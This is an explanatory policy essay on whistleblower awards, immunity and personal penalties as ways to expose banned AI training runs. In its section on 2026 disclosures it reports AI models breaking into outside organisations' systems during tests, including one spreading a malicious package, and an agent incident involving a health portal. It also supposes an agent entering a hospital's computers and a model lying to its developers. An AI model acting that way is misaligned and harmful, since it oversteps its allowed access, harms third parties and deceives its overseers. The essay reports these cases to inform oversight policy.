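Later studies suggest that award programmes also prevent fraud. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee (2022) studied the law that created the SEC's programme. It changed little for companies that were already subject to state reward laws because state pension funds owned their shares. Berger and Lee compared these companies with those that faced such rewards for the first time, and estimated that the law cut the probability of accounting fraud by 12% to 22%. Jetson Leder-Luis studied four sets of lawsuits by informants over fraud against Medicare, the American health insurance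 programme for older people. The defendants paid $1.9 billion in settlements, and he estimated that the suits saved Medicare nearly $19 billion by discouraging similar fraud.

In 2014 the Bank of England and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority reviewed the American whistleblower award programmes and found no empirical evidence that awards had increased the number or quality of reports. Later studies suggest that this conclusion was too pessimistic.

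The size of the reward also seems to matter. Yuval Feldman and Orly Lobel (2010) asked about 2,000 American employees how they would respond to imaginary misconduct. When people thought the misconduct was seriously wrong, a small reward could make them less likely to report it than no reward, perhaps because it made a moral decision feel like a poorly paid job. But in a laboratory experiment by Jeffrey Butler, Danila Serra and Giancarlo Spagnolo (2020), money made people more willing to report and did little to weaken their other motives.

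Overall, this is good evidence that large awards lead employees to expose fraud, but weaker evidence about AI. Fraud has victims who have lost money and accounts that an investigator can check, whereas a banned training run may have hurt nobody and may look legal from outside. But insiders are also more valuable in AI, because the authorities have few other ways to find out about a banned run.

### Protection without payment

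The AI proposals mostly protect people who report, without paying them. The exception concerns chips.

| Measure | What people can report | Who gets protection from retaliation | Payment for reporting | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC programme | Violations of securities law | Employees who report to the SEC | 10–30% of sanctions collected | In force |
| California SB 53 | Catastrophic dangers and breaches of the act | Staff whose job is to deal with the risk of serious safety incidents | None | In force |
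| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | AI-related breaches of federal law, security weaknesses, failures to respond to serious dangers | Current and former employees and contractors | None | Pending in Congress |
| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Violations of export controls | People who report violations | 10–30% of fines collected | Passed by the Senate; not law |

SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing covered staff who report a catastrophic danger, and requires large developers to set up an anonymous internal reporting channel. But *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed which staff are covered. A safety researcher who assesses the model is covered, but an engineer who fixes its code probably isn't. An older California law would protect the engineer if she reported illegal conduct by the company, but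 not if she reported a training run that was dangerous yet legal.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Their main complaint was that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but the risks that worried them weren't illegal yet, as *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains.

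The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would fill much of this gap. It would cover a company's failure to respond properly to a specific danger to the public, whether or not the company has broken any other law. Under the bill's text on congress.wiki, an employee who proved retaliation would get her job back with the same seniority, twice the back pay she was owed, and compensation. She would first complain to the Department of Labor and could then go to court. According to Fisher Phillips' *Congress Considers AI Whistleblower Law*, no nondisclosure or arbitration agreement could take these rights away, and people who lied or reported in bad faith would get no protection.

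Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the bill in May 2025. He tried to pass it by unanimous consent in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Like the other bills, it lapses in early January.

Protection of this kind has a serious weakness because the employee has to prove why the company punished her. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the objection had nothing to do with the firing and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. An award avoids this problem because it depends on whether the report was useful, which is easier to establish than an employer's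 motives.

The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act copies the SEC's model almost exactly. Informants whose original information leads to fines for breaking export controls would get 10% to 30% of the money collected. Those excluded from awards include known terrorists, criminals and some federal employees (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). Foreigners could claim awards too, which matters because most violations happen abroad. In a March 2025 case, Singapore arrested three people over $390 million worth of AI servers after an anonymous tip, according to an *Issue Brief* from IAPS, an AI policy think tank.

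The argument for paying staff to report violations is that officials otherwise learn of them too late. According to Lawfare, the chip manufacturer TSMC reported a violation to the American authorities only after another company, TechInsights, had alerted it. By then, millions of chips had gone to China.

The Senate passed the bill without objection on 20 May 2026, according to *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* (Fang, 2026). Its prospects in the House are unclear. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) lists four chip bills whose provisions lawmakers hoped to add to the annual defence act, and this bill isn't one of them. Some informants may not need the bill, because a Justice Department pilot programme can already reward reports of export violations, according to National Law Review's *Reporting Technology Import/Export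 Violations*.

None of these measures would pay the engineer simply for revealing the training run. A legislature could add an award to the ban, but awarding a percentage of the fine, as the SEC does, works only when fines are large. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million wouldn't meet the SEC's threshold, which is more than $1 million. If it did, a 30% award would be $300,000, about what the engineer gains in a year by working at the company instead of in her next-best job. It would be better to promise a fixed sum, such as $5 million, for evidence that stops a banned run.

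### Being paid to keep quiet

The engineer already has a financial incentive not to report, refuse or leave. AI companies pay much of their staff's income in shares, which normally vest (become the employee's own) over about four years. Suppose she received $1.2 million of shares when she joined 18 months ago. She now owns $450,000 of them and loses the other $750,000 if she leaves or is fired.

If she reports the training run and the news halves the company's value, the shares she already owns lose another $225,000. Reporting could therefore cost her $975,000, not counting legal fees. The average SEC award in 2026 was about $2.4 million, so she would need roughly a 40% chance of an award that size to break even.

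Vesting gives staff a financial reason to stay silent, and that reason is strongest when the company is doing well out of something dangerous. Companies use vesting to keep staff from leaving, not to silence them, and holding unvested shares doesn't mean an engineer has been bribed.

OpenAI went much further with its exit agreements. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that people leaving the company had to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, or risk losing shares that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. Sayidali and colleagues put the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He said this equity was about 85% of his family's wealth.

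After the coverage, Sam Altman said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. The company released most former employees from the promise. It also changed a policy that had let it exclude former staff from share sales, which mattered because its shares weren't publicly traded. In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers complained to the SEC that OpenAI's agreements had also required staff to waive their right to whistleblower awards. OpenAI said its policy protected employees' right to report.

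Kokotajlo won because the terms were embarrassing and journalists heard about them. The law helped him very little. The next employee may work for a company that is harder to embarrass, which is a good reason for legislatures to forbid such agreements.

Even without such a clause, employees who resign can lose unvested shares. Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 before his equity vested, the Indian news outlet NDTV reported that month. In a widely read post, he said that the companies were "gambling with our lives", according to the Los Angeles Times.

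An award programme wouldn't have paid Coxon, because he was objecting to the whole race rather than reporting a violation, but a resignation fund might have. However, people may have listened to him partly because he gave up money to say what he did. If a fund had made up his loss, his resignation would have been weaker evidence that he meant what he said. This is a drawback of such funds, though it probably matters less than the number of people who stay silent because they can't afford to leave.

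Companies could reduce the pressure to stay by letting anyone who resigns over safety keep the shares that would have vested in the next year. The insurance schemes in the next sections would also reduce this pressure by making dangerous jobs less attractive. In a story in Extinction Bounties' *The Forward*, a scientist would have to spend a quarter of her pay on liability insurance to join a careless firm.

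### Ruth Grant's test

In *Strings Attached* (2012), the political theorist Ruth Grant argues that incentives are a form of power. Like force and persuasion, they are a way to get someone to act differently, and an offer can be an abuse of power even if the person is free to refuse it. Grant asks whether an incentive serves a legitimate purpose, whether people can respond to it voluntarily, and how it affects their character. For an engineer offered money to report, refuse or leave, this means asking whether the money bypasses her judgement, corrupts her or exploits her need.

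Persuading the engineer would mean giving her reasons to think the training run is wrong, whereas a $5 million award might lead her to report it without considering whether it is. This is less worrying because officials, rather than the engineer, decide who is guilty, and under the SEC's model she gets nothing unless her evidence holds up. The money influences whether she reports, but other people judge her evidence. Safety-linked pay is worse in this respect. A team lead whose bonus depends on passing a particular test has a reason to stop asking whether the test is any good, and he is often the person best placed to notice that it isn't.

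The OpenAI agreement does worst of all. It offered people money to stop saying what they believed, whatever they believed.

### Informing on colleagues for profit

Many people find paid informants repellent. Suppose a team lead confides in an engineer over lunch about his worries over test results, and she sells what he said to the government. If anyone in a laboratory might do this, people will stop telling each other when a model frightens them, which makes the laboratory dangerous.

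Part of the reply is that the team lead isn't entitled to her silence about this. Friends can expect discretion about a divorce or a drinking problem, but not about a secret project that might kill strangers. Her motive for reporting it doesn't change that. Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges honest prices because cheating is bad for business. The team lead has no more reason to complain than the shopkeeper's customers do, since they are treated rightly even though his reason is selfish.

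The objection about trust is stronger, but legislators can answer it by paying only for evidence of serious violations, such as a banned training run or a lie to the regulator, and not for reports that a colleague expressed doubts. They can also give a larger award to an informant who raised the problem inside the company first, as the SEC does. But they should keep that step optional, because in the example, going to the chief executive would only warn him to hide the evidence.

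Outside testers avoid the problem because they aren't betraying anyone. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, recommended in 2023 that AI companies and others try paying members of the public for finding dangerous flaws in models. A small OpenAI contest of this kind for ChatGPT had already drawn 1,500 entries and awarded 20 prizes of $500 in credits. But outsiders would never find the secret model, because they can test only models they can use.

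### Waiting for a bigger award

An informant whose award is a percentage of a daily fine earns more by waiting to report. If a laboratory were fined $1 billion a day, an engineer entitled to 10% would gain $100 million for each day she said nothing. Such a delay would be harmful in a fraud case, but worse with a dangerous training run, because she might wait until the run had finished.

Competition for the award encourages early reporting, but it works least well when very few people know about the violation. Suppose an employee's award grows by 2% a day, but there is a 5% chance each day that a colleague reports first and takes it all. Waiting a day multiplies her expected award by 1.02 × 0.95, or about 0.97, so she does better to report at once. If only she and the team lead know, and the chance that he reports is 1% a day, the multiplier is about 1.01, so waiting increases her expected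 award.

The SEC also reduces awards when informants delay, and it reduced eight in fiscal year 2025. For AI, legislators should go further and make the award fall over time. They could set it at $5 million for a report that stops the run and $1 million for one that arrives after the run has finished. The informant would then profit from preventing the danger. An employee who secretly encouraged the violation so that she could report it should get nothing.

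### Paying for what duty requires

An engineer who knows that a training run could kill millions of people ought to report it without being paid, so paying her to do it seems like paying a man not to push children into a pond.

But we pay nurses and firefighters to do things that would be their duty anyway once they were next to the patient or the fire. Duties also have limits. Most people think that someone must save a drowning child even if it ruins his shoes, but far fewer think he must do so if he would lose his career and most of his savings. A Senate committee drafting the law behind the SEC's programme recognised that informants risk "career suicide". An award of up to $975,000 would only repay the engineer's losses, and it is hard to see how that could corrupt anyone.

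Above that amount she profits, which is justified only if the money brings forward people who would otherwise stay quiet. Evidence from fraud suggests that it does. It also suggests that a token reward might be the worst choice, since it could insult people who would have acted on principle without persuading the rest.

An engineer with large debts, or a visa that depends on her job, may find it very hard to refuse a $5 million award, and she may not realise how long she will wait or how likely she is to get nothing. Grant discusses a similar worry about paying poor people to take part in medical experiments. Offering them less money wouldn't make them less poor, so it is better to reduce the risk. The engineer should get legal protection, free advice and enough to live on while officials investigate, whether or not she wins an award later. She could then decide whether to report much more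 freely than if she had to gamble on winning one.

The team lead is a harder case. He has the best evidence, but paying him may look outrageous because he helped to commit the offence. Bradley Birkenfeld, a banker who had helped rich Americans hide money at the Swiss bank UBS, told the American authorities how the bank did it. A court sentenced him to 40 months in prison because he had concealed his own part from investigators, and in 2012 the tax authorities paid him $104 million for the information he had revealed. The two decisions are less contradictory than they sound, since they concerned different conduct. The SEC is less generous and reduced four awards in fiscal year 2025 because the informants had taken part in the wrongdoing or profited from it. A smaller award for the team lead seems right, as long as it is still large enough to persuade him to report before the run finishes.

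## Whether personal penalties make people careful or secretive

Suppose a team lead faces five years in prison for his part in a banned training run. He might cancel the next run, as legislators intended, or he might delete the test results and tell his colleagues to stop putting their worries in writing. Either choice makes prison less likely, but deleting a file is much easier than cancelling a project.

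The deterrence argument for personal penalties depends on how people respond to them. Nobody has tried imprisoning AI developers for dangerous training runs, so the evidence comes from people such as bankers, drivers, parents and air traffic controllers. It suggests that personal liability makes people more careful when others will find out what went wrong anyway. But the threat of punishment tends to make people hide their mistakes when the authorities rely mostly on people to report themselves.

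### Bankers with more to lose

In the early nineteenth century, an American wife's property generally became her husband's, so his creditors could take it if his business failed. States later protected wives' property from their husbands' creditors, but only for couples who married after the laws passed. Two bankers in the same town could therefore have very different amounts at stake because one had married a few years before the other. Bankers' personal property was at risk because shareholders in a failed national bank could lose their shares and also owe up to the shares' face value.

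*For Richer, for Poorer* (Koudijs, Salisbury and Sran, 2021) used these laws to study New England banks between 1867 and 1880. Banks whose managers had married after such a law passed, and so had less to lose, borrowed more relative to their capital and made more risky and fraudulent loans. They also lost more capital and deposits in the depression of 1873 to 1878.

The marriage dates were not random, and the men who married later may have been younger and bolder. But the effects were largest for the bankers whose liability had fallen the most, which is hard to explain by age alone. The researchers also found no evidence that limiting liability had increased local investment, so the more cautious bankers don't seem to have held it back.

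The protected bankers were also slower to recognise losses on bad loans. The bankers with more personal liability were therefore more candid, contrary to the worry that penalties make people secretive. A likely reason is that hiding a bad loan didn't reduce what a banker would owe if the bank failed. If his own house was at stake, he did better to admit the loss early, before it grew. Criminal penalties are different, because someone who successfully hides a crime avoids the penalty entirely.

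### Britain's senior managers

The British rules that make a named manager responsible for each part of a bank are a closer model for AI companies. The Prudential Regulation Authority, one of the two regulators that enforce the rules, evaluated them in 2020, and about 95% of the firms it surveyed said the rules had improved individual behaviour. That is weak evidence, because a bank has little to gain by telling its regulator that the rules don't work. A comparison group is also hard to find, since all British banks came under the rules at the same time.

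The regulators announced a first round of reforms on 22 April 2026, covering things like criminal record checks and the documents that set out who is responsible for what. According to Reed Smith's *FCA and PRA confirm changes to SM&CR* (2026), the industry had told them that the regime was broadly effective but that approvals, certification and other paperwork were too burdensome. According to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026), the government and the regulators want to halve the total burden while keeping individual accountability, and further cuts need legislation. A country with a large financial industry is therefore keeping personal responsibility after ten years of it, while reducing the paperwork. This shows that the rules are tolerable, but not that they prevent disasters.

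One early case suggests that personal penalties can protect people who speak up. In 2018 British regulators fined Jes Staley, then the chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to find out who had written an anonymous letter complaining about a recent recruit. An AI executive who tried to identify the person behind an anonymous safety complaint would deserve a similar penalty.

### Getting caught

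In *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), the criminologist Daniel Nagin reviewed research on crime and concluded that the chance of getting caught deters people much more than the length of the sentence. He discusses a study of young offenders in Florida by the economists David Lee and Justin McCrary, which found that offending barely changed when they turned 18, even though courts then treated them as adults and the time they could expect to spend locked up for the same offence more than doubled.

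Most of this research is about street crime. Longer sentences may deter executives more, because a chief executive can pay a lawyer to explain the sentence and has months to think it over, while a teenager who steals a car may not know what the sentence is. There is less research on corporate crime, but a 2016 review led by the criminologist Natalie Schell-Busey found that combining measures such as inspections, education and penalties worked better than using a single measure.

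The severity of a penalty can matter too. Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote (2001), in *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection*, found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when either the fine or the chance of getting caught went up. Drivers with convictions for violent or property offences ran more red lights than others, but responded just as strongly to a higher fine. Younger drivers and people with older cars responded the most, perhaps because they had less money. If so, a flat fine would influence engineers more than chief executives.

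For a ban on superintelligence, this means that raising the chance of detection from 5% to 50% would probably deter people much more than raising the prison sentence from five years to 20. At a Senate hearing in September 2026, several witnesses proposed measures that would aid detection. Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who gave up his OpenAI equity, wanted to require companies to disclose their incident logs to third parties. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, wanted independent researchers to have the same access as employees throughout development, according to LaCasse, in *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability*.

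Detecting an offence isn't enough if prosecutors can't prove it. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told the same hearing that hacking laws could be of limited use because they require proof of intent, a standard written for human offenders. A 20-year maximum sentence that prosecutors can almost never obtain may deter less than a modest penalty for an offence they can prove, such as failing to keep the logs.

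### When a fine becomes a price

Penalties can also make behaviour worse. *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000) reports the best-known example, from ten day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where a teacher had to stay behind when parents collected their children late. The economists counted the late parents for four weeks. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, about $3, for each child collected more than ten minutes late, and the other four changed nothing. The number of late parents at the six centres roughly doubled over several weeks, and that number stayed high when the centres dropped the fine after twelve weeks.

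One explanation is that lateness used to make parents feel guilty, and the fine turned it into a service they could buy. Another is that parents learned from the fine that the worst outcome was losing $3. Before, they didn't know what would happen if they kept coming late, and they might have feared that the centre would refuse to take their child.

This was a small study, and a later one suggests the opposite. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues (2020) described a day-care centre to people online and asked how they would behave. People expected to be late less often when there was a fine, and the effect disappeared when the fine was removed. The researchers also looked for the change in moral attitudes that is supposed to explain the original result, but didn't find it in their first results. However, people may not predict their own behaviour well, especially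 when the question makes lateness sound bad. The fair conclusion is that a fine can backfire but usually doesn't.

A fine is most likely to feel like a price when it is small compared with what the offender gains, everyone knows the amount in advance, and the offender can pay and carry on without anyone thinking worse of him. California's maximum fine for a false safety report fits this description uncomfortably well. An executive who used to worry vaguely that a false report might end the company now knows that the fine is at most $1 million. If the company also pays his personal fines, he has even less reason to treat them as blame.

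Almost nobody thinks of prison as the price of a crime. Losing a licence to train models isn't much like a price either, because the company can't pay and continue training. Legislators worried about the day-care result should therefore avoid small fixed fines for serious violations and raise the penalty for each repeat violation, rather than avoid penalties altogether.

### Just culture in aviation

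An air traffic controller can often hide a mistake, unlike a parent who arrives late at a day-care centre. If he lets two planes get too close but they pass each other safely, the pilots may not notice. Then, unless he reports it, nobody learns that the busy routes they were flying cross at a bad angle. Because aviation accidents are so rare, these near misses are the best warning of the next accident.

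Fear of prosecution can make air traffic controllers keep quiet about incidents. After a workshop held by the European air-traffic agency Eurocontrol and the European Commission, the journalist Julian Moxon reported Eurocontrol's complaint that unwarranted prosecutions create a "don't get caught" culture in which people file few reports. Its example was a 1998 incident in Amsterdam, in which Delta Air Lines pilots abandoned their take-off in low visibility after spotting another plane. One Eurocontrol official told FlightGlobal that controllers probably failed to report more than ten incidents for every one they reported, though this was a guess.

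The aviation industry's answer is called just culture. The psychologist James Reason described it as an atmosphere of trust in which people feel encouraged to give safety information but also know the line between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour. GAIN Working Group E, a group of aviation safety specialists, distinguishes between human error, negligence, recklessness and intentional violation. Someone who makes a human error does the wrong thing without meaning to, while someone who commits an intentional violation knows what the result will be and goes ahead.

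Under the version the group recommends, an organisation punishes recklessness and intentional violations, but not honest errors or ordinary negligence. To decide whether to blame someone, investigators can ask whether an equally qualified colleague would have acted differently in the same circumstances. If the colleague probably wouldn't have, punishing the person on duty achieves nothing, because the next person will make the same mistake.

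Just culture doesn't protect everyone who reports. An engineer who leaves a test environment connected to the internet because the instructions are confusing should be safe from punishment, but one who knows it is connected and starts the test anyway because he wants to go home should not.

### What happened in Denmark

In 2000 the chairman of the Danish air traffic controllers' association explained on prime-time television why his members didn't report incidents. Parliament changed the law the next year. Controllers and pilots now had to report incidents, but the authorities couldn't prosecute them on the basis of their reports. According to SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark*, they had to report within 72 hours, and the immunity didn't cover accidents, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Failing to report carried a fine, and anyone who leaked who had filed a report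 could also face punishment.

Controllers filed about 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the first year after it. Reports of planes getting too close rose less, from 15 to between 40 and 50. If the true number of such incidents stayed the same, controllers had previously been reporting only about a third of them. Reports from pilots rose too, by more than 75%, according to Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), a paper its government presented to an international conference.

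It is unclear how much of the increase in reports was due to immunity, because other changes made at the same time could also have raised the number. Reporting became compulsory, controllers could do it from any computer, and their employer hired investigators who told them what had come of their reports. More reports also don't prove that flying became safer, though the Danish authorities did find many cases in which a plane might have strayed onto a runway, and took action.

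For *From Punitive Action to Confidential Reporting* (2007), Dekker and Laursen spent two years with an unnamed organisation of 1,400 people that did dangerous work. At first, anyone involved in an incident had to report to a line manager, who would usually reprimand or retrain them. About six months into the study, the organisation let staff report confidentially to a safety team made up of their colleagues.

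Under the old system, people eagerly confessed to mistakes but admitted as little as possible, because "I made a mistake and I'll be more careful" satisfied the manager and ended the questions. One employee said that he hadn't told the truth and that his manager had encouraged this by assuming a single cause. After the change, the number and quality of reports rose. But employees said that feeling they could make a difference mattered most to them, more than the lack of punishment.

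The study covered one organisation with no comparison group, and the researchers were closely involved in the new system. Still, the shallow confession is worth watching for in AI. A company threatened with a penalty may report every incident on time and blame each one on a misconfigured test. That explanation could be true but incomplete. Investigators would learn that somebody ticked the wrong box, but not that the tests had to finish by Friday.

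### The L'Aquila scientists

On 6 April 2009 an earthquake killed more than 300 people in and around L'Aquila, in central Italy. Smaller tremors had frightened residents for months, and six days earlier a group of experts had met there to assess the danger. Just before the meeting, Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's civil protection agency, told a television interviewer that the situation was favourable because the tremors were releasing energy. He agreed that people should relax with a glass of wine. Relatives of the victims later said that such reassurances had persuaded their families to stay indoors on the night of the earthquake.

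In October 2012 an Italian court convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The charge was that they had negligently played down the risk of an earthquake, as Mackinnon (2014) explains, but many people around the world concluded that Italy was jailing scientists for failing to predict one, which nobody can do. The trial judge criticised their "conscious and uncritical" participation in a "media operation" to calm the public, according to Physics World.

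In 2014, an appeals court cleared the six scientists, who had only taken part in the meeting. It cut the sentence of De Bernardinis, who had reassured the public, to two years, suspended. Scientific American's *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* (2014) reports that the court acquitted him over 16 of the deaths but not over the other 13. Italy's highest court upheld the scientists' acquittals and De Bernardinis's conviction in November 2015.

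That outcome seems roughly fair, but it took five years of investigations and trials. The day after the first verdict, before the appeal, the physicist Luciano Maiani resigned as head of the government's main commission on disaster risks, saying that its members could no longer work calmly. Other senior members also resigned. Leaving such a commission stops experts from playing down risks, but also from warning people about them.

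A ban on AI would produce the same problem if prosecutors charged everybody who attended a safety meeting. A researcher who thinks the model is probably fine, but isn't certain, would do best to stay away from the meeting. It would be much safer to prosecute only people who told the public or the regulator something they knew the evidence didn't support.

### Two AI disclosures in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, AI companies had disclosed several cases in which their models hacked other people's systems. In July Anthropic announced that its models had broken into three outside organisations during badly configured tests, the earliest in April. One of the models had created a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency. OpenAI delayed telling the Australian government about an incident involving the portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance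 scheme.

A supporter of personal liability could argue that it would have brought both incidents to light sooner. Anthropic's public account came more than three months after the first tests. If a named executive had been answerable for break-ins during tests, she would probably have had someone read the logs in April. And if an executive at OpenAI had faced a fine for each day that Australia wasn't told, it is hard to believe the company would have delayed its message.

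There is also a good case that personal penalties would make people secretive. The first person to notice that a model has broken into a stranger's computers can currently tell her boss without much fear. If the discovery could send someone to prison, her boss will call a lawyer first, and the lawyer may well advise everyone to write nothing down. The Hawley–Murphy bill could unintentionally make this worse, because a developer's liability would depend partly on what it knew, and a public account of one break-in would be strong evidence that the company knew about the danger before the next one.

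The two disclosures can't settle whether penalties make people careful or secretive. Anthropic published its account when its staff faced little personal liability, which suggests that threats aren't always necessary. But OpenAI delayed under the same conditions, so the absence of threats doesn't seem to guarantee prompt disclosure. The effect of penalties depends a lot on the reason for a delay. If nobody at a company realises what an agent has done, making one person responsible for finding out should help. If people do realise and are deciding how to disclose it, the threat of prosecution for the incident may prolong the discussion, while a reporting deadline should shorten it.

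The effect of penalties also depends on whether outsiders would find out anyway. Victims of a break-in often do. Hugging Face, for example, had announced its own breach before OpenAI told it whose agents were responsible. Hiding a break-in is therefore risky, and heavier penalties should mostly make companies more careful. But no outsider will notice a banned training run that stays inside one building, or a test in which a model lied to its developers. The authorities need insiders to report these cases, and penalties on those insiders are much more likely to make them hide what happened.

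### Quieter executives, timid researchers and projects abroad

A law against recklessness already gives executives a reason to keep their worries about AI to themselves. But an executive who says his model is safe when it isn't repeats De Bernardinis's mistake, so his lawyers will tell him not to discuss the danger at all. His silence would be a loss, because warnings from people who run AI companies have done a lot to persuade legislators that the danger deserves their attention.

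One solution is to stop prosecutors from using general estimates of AI risk to prove that someone was reckless about a particular model. American courts already have a similar rule for repairs. If a shop fixes its broken stairs after a customer falls, the customer normally can't use the repair to prove that the shop was negligent, since owners might otherwise leave the stairs broken. Legislators could also require each company to give its regulator a written estimate of the danger from each new model. Executives then couldn't avoid a penalty by keeping quiet, and a dishonest estimate would be a violation.

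Safety researchers might become timid too. Some of them train models to deceive people, or test how well a model can hack, to learn how to prevent such behavior. A broad ban could make this work look like a crime. Extinction Bounties' *The Catches* says that massive fines and poorly defined violations might lead researchers to avoid advanced work altogether, including work on AI safety. It calls this perhaps the biggest concern about its own proposal.

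In 2005 David Studdert and colleagues published a survey of 824 Pennsylvania doctors in specialties where patients often sue. Of these, 93% said they practised defensive medicine, for instance by ordering unnecessary tests, and 42% said they had restricted their practice in the previous three years, for instance by avoiding risky procedures or patients with complicated problems. Doctors angry about lawsuits may exaggerate, but even if the true figures were half as high, some very sick people would have had trouble finding a doctor. Researchers who study the most dangerous AI behaviours are in much the same position as trauma surgeons. A licence for approved safety research would protect most of them, as long as officials could grant it in weeks rather than years.

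Personal penalties might also push projects abroad. At the September hearing, Senator Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that America must keep innovating and not fall behind China. She was arguing against holding back AI in general, but personal penalties strengthen that worry, because a company can pay a fine and stay, while a researcher facing prison may prefer to live elsewhere. Scientists do sometimes move because of government policy. The biologist Roger Pedersen left California for Cambridge, England, when American policy on embryonic stem cells became uncertain in 2001.

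A frontier AI project is much harder to move than a stem cell laboratory, because it needs a huge number of chips and enough electricity for a city. Penalties on people can also apply to what they do abroad. In October 2022 the United States forbade Americans to help make advanced chips at certain Chinese factories without a licence, and several suppliers quickly told their American staff to stop work there. But many AI researchers aren't American, and an American court is unlikely to punish a French engineer who goes home to join a new laboratory. A national ban with long prison terms would probably push a modest number of people abroad and move few large projects in the short run. Over ten years it could move more, if another country built the data centres and welcomed the projects. An international agreement would mostly solve this, since there would be few good places to go.

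### Immunity for prompt reports, and a crime of hiding things

Legislators can try to keep people both careful and honest by treating the mistake and the cover-up separately. Suppose the team lead carelessly leaves a test connected to the internet, and an agent gets into a hospital's computers. His carelessness carries two years in prison. If he reports it, a court will certainly convict him, and if he says nothing, there is a 10% chance that anyone finds out. The expected time in prison under different rules is:

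| Rule | If he reports the break-in | If he hides it |
|---|---|---|
| Two years for the mistake | 2 years | 0.2 years |
| The same, plus five years for hiding it | 2 years | 0.7 years |
| Immunity for prompt reports | None | 0.2 years |
| Immunity, plus five years for hiding it | None | 0.7 years |

Without immunity, he does better to stay quiet, even with the extra five years. The extra penalty for hiding the break-in would have to exceed 18 years before reporting became the better choice, which is absurd for a careless mistake. He does better to report if he has immunity, even if hiding the break-in carries no extra penalty. If the chance of discovery were 50%, an extra penalty of just over two years would be enough without immunity. So when violations are hard to detect, immunity is far more useful than a heavier penalty.

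American competition law provides some evidence that immunity works for serious crimes. The Justice Department used to get about one application a year from companies willing to confess to fixing prices. In 1993 it promised automatic immunity to the first member of a cartel to come forward before an investigation began, and to that company's cooperating employees. Applications rose to more than one a month. Nathan Miller (2009) compared cartel discoveries before and after the change, and estimated that the new policy had made detection much more likely and discouraged new cartels from forming. His estimate relies on a model because undetected cartels can't be counted.

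Immunity works in price-fixing cases partly because the penalties are harsh. Executives face prison, so they have a strong reason to confess before their partners do. Someone who supports long sentences for training banned models therefore has a good reason to support immunity as well.

The price-fixing model fits a secret training run better than the Danish one. Danish immunity is for honest mistakes, but everyone who knows enough to expose a banned run may have taken part in it deliberately. If the first participant to report the run goes free, the engineer and the team lead each have to worry that the other will report first. The chief executive shouldn't qualify for immunity, just as the Justice Department's policy excluded a company that had clearly led the conspiracy.

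For accidents such as the hospital break-in, the Danish conditions are a good start. Immunity should cover error and ordinary negligence, but not recklessness, and should require a report within a short deadline, such as 72 hours. The regulator could still order the team lead to retrain or take him off dangerous tests, and the hospital could still claim compensation from the company. Without these limits, he might stop being careful because a quick email would excuse anything. In Denmark, if a pilot reported a controller's mistake, the controller kept his protection as long as he reported it too. The same rule could apply to an AI company and the victim of its agent.

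Giving immunity to people who report means that some guilty people will go unpunished. A patient whose operation was delayed by the break-in may be furious that the man responsible got immunity for reporting it, and her objection is reasonable. But if the threat of prison had kept him quiet, he would have escaped punishment anyway, and the next hospital would have had the same problem.

Immunity also lets the law require the team lead to testify. The United States Constitution protects people from having to incriminate themselves, so a law can't order him to confess to a crime unless prosecutors are barred from using his testimony against him. Companies have no such protection, so a legislature can order them to report incidents without granting immunity. California already gives large AI developers 15 days to report a serious safety incident, and New York's new law gives them 72 hours, but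 the fines fall on the company rather than on whoever decided to hide the incident.

A separate crime of concealment would cover that person. It should apply to anyone who knowingly destroys evidence, lies to the regulator or orders others to keep quiet about a serious incident, but not to the engineer merely because she heard rumours and didn't pass them on. Prosecutors would find it easier to prove than recklessness about extinction, since they would only have to show that the chief executive knew about a break-in and said there hadn't been one.

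The penalty for hiding an offence must be at least as heavy as the penalty for the offence. Florida changed its law on fatal crashes for this reason. A drunk driver who killed someone and waited for the police faced at least four years in prison, but one who fled and sobered up before the police found him could get much less. In 2012 a driver hit two cyclists in Miami, killed one of them and left. He was sentenced to less than a year in jail. In 2014 the state introduced the same four-year minimum for leaving the scene of a fatal crash.

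## Fines paid to bounty hunters and covered by insurers

Immunity and reporting deadlines bring in information from people who are at least partly willing to give it. Another way to find a secret training run is to fine the offenders and pay the money to anyone who can prove the run happened. Robin Hanson has proposed enforcing almost all criminal law this way, and Extinction Bounties would apply a version of his scheme to AI.

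### Hanson's scheme

Under *Privately Enforced & Punished Crime*, legislatures would still decide what counts as a crime, and judges would still decide who is guilty. Hanson would make three changes:

- **Insurance:** Everyone must have an insurer that can pay at least a few million dollars if a court convicts them.
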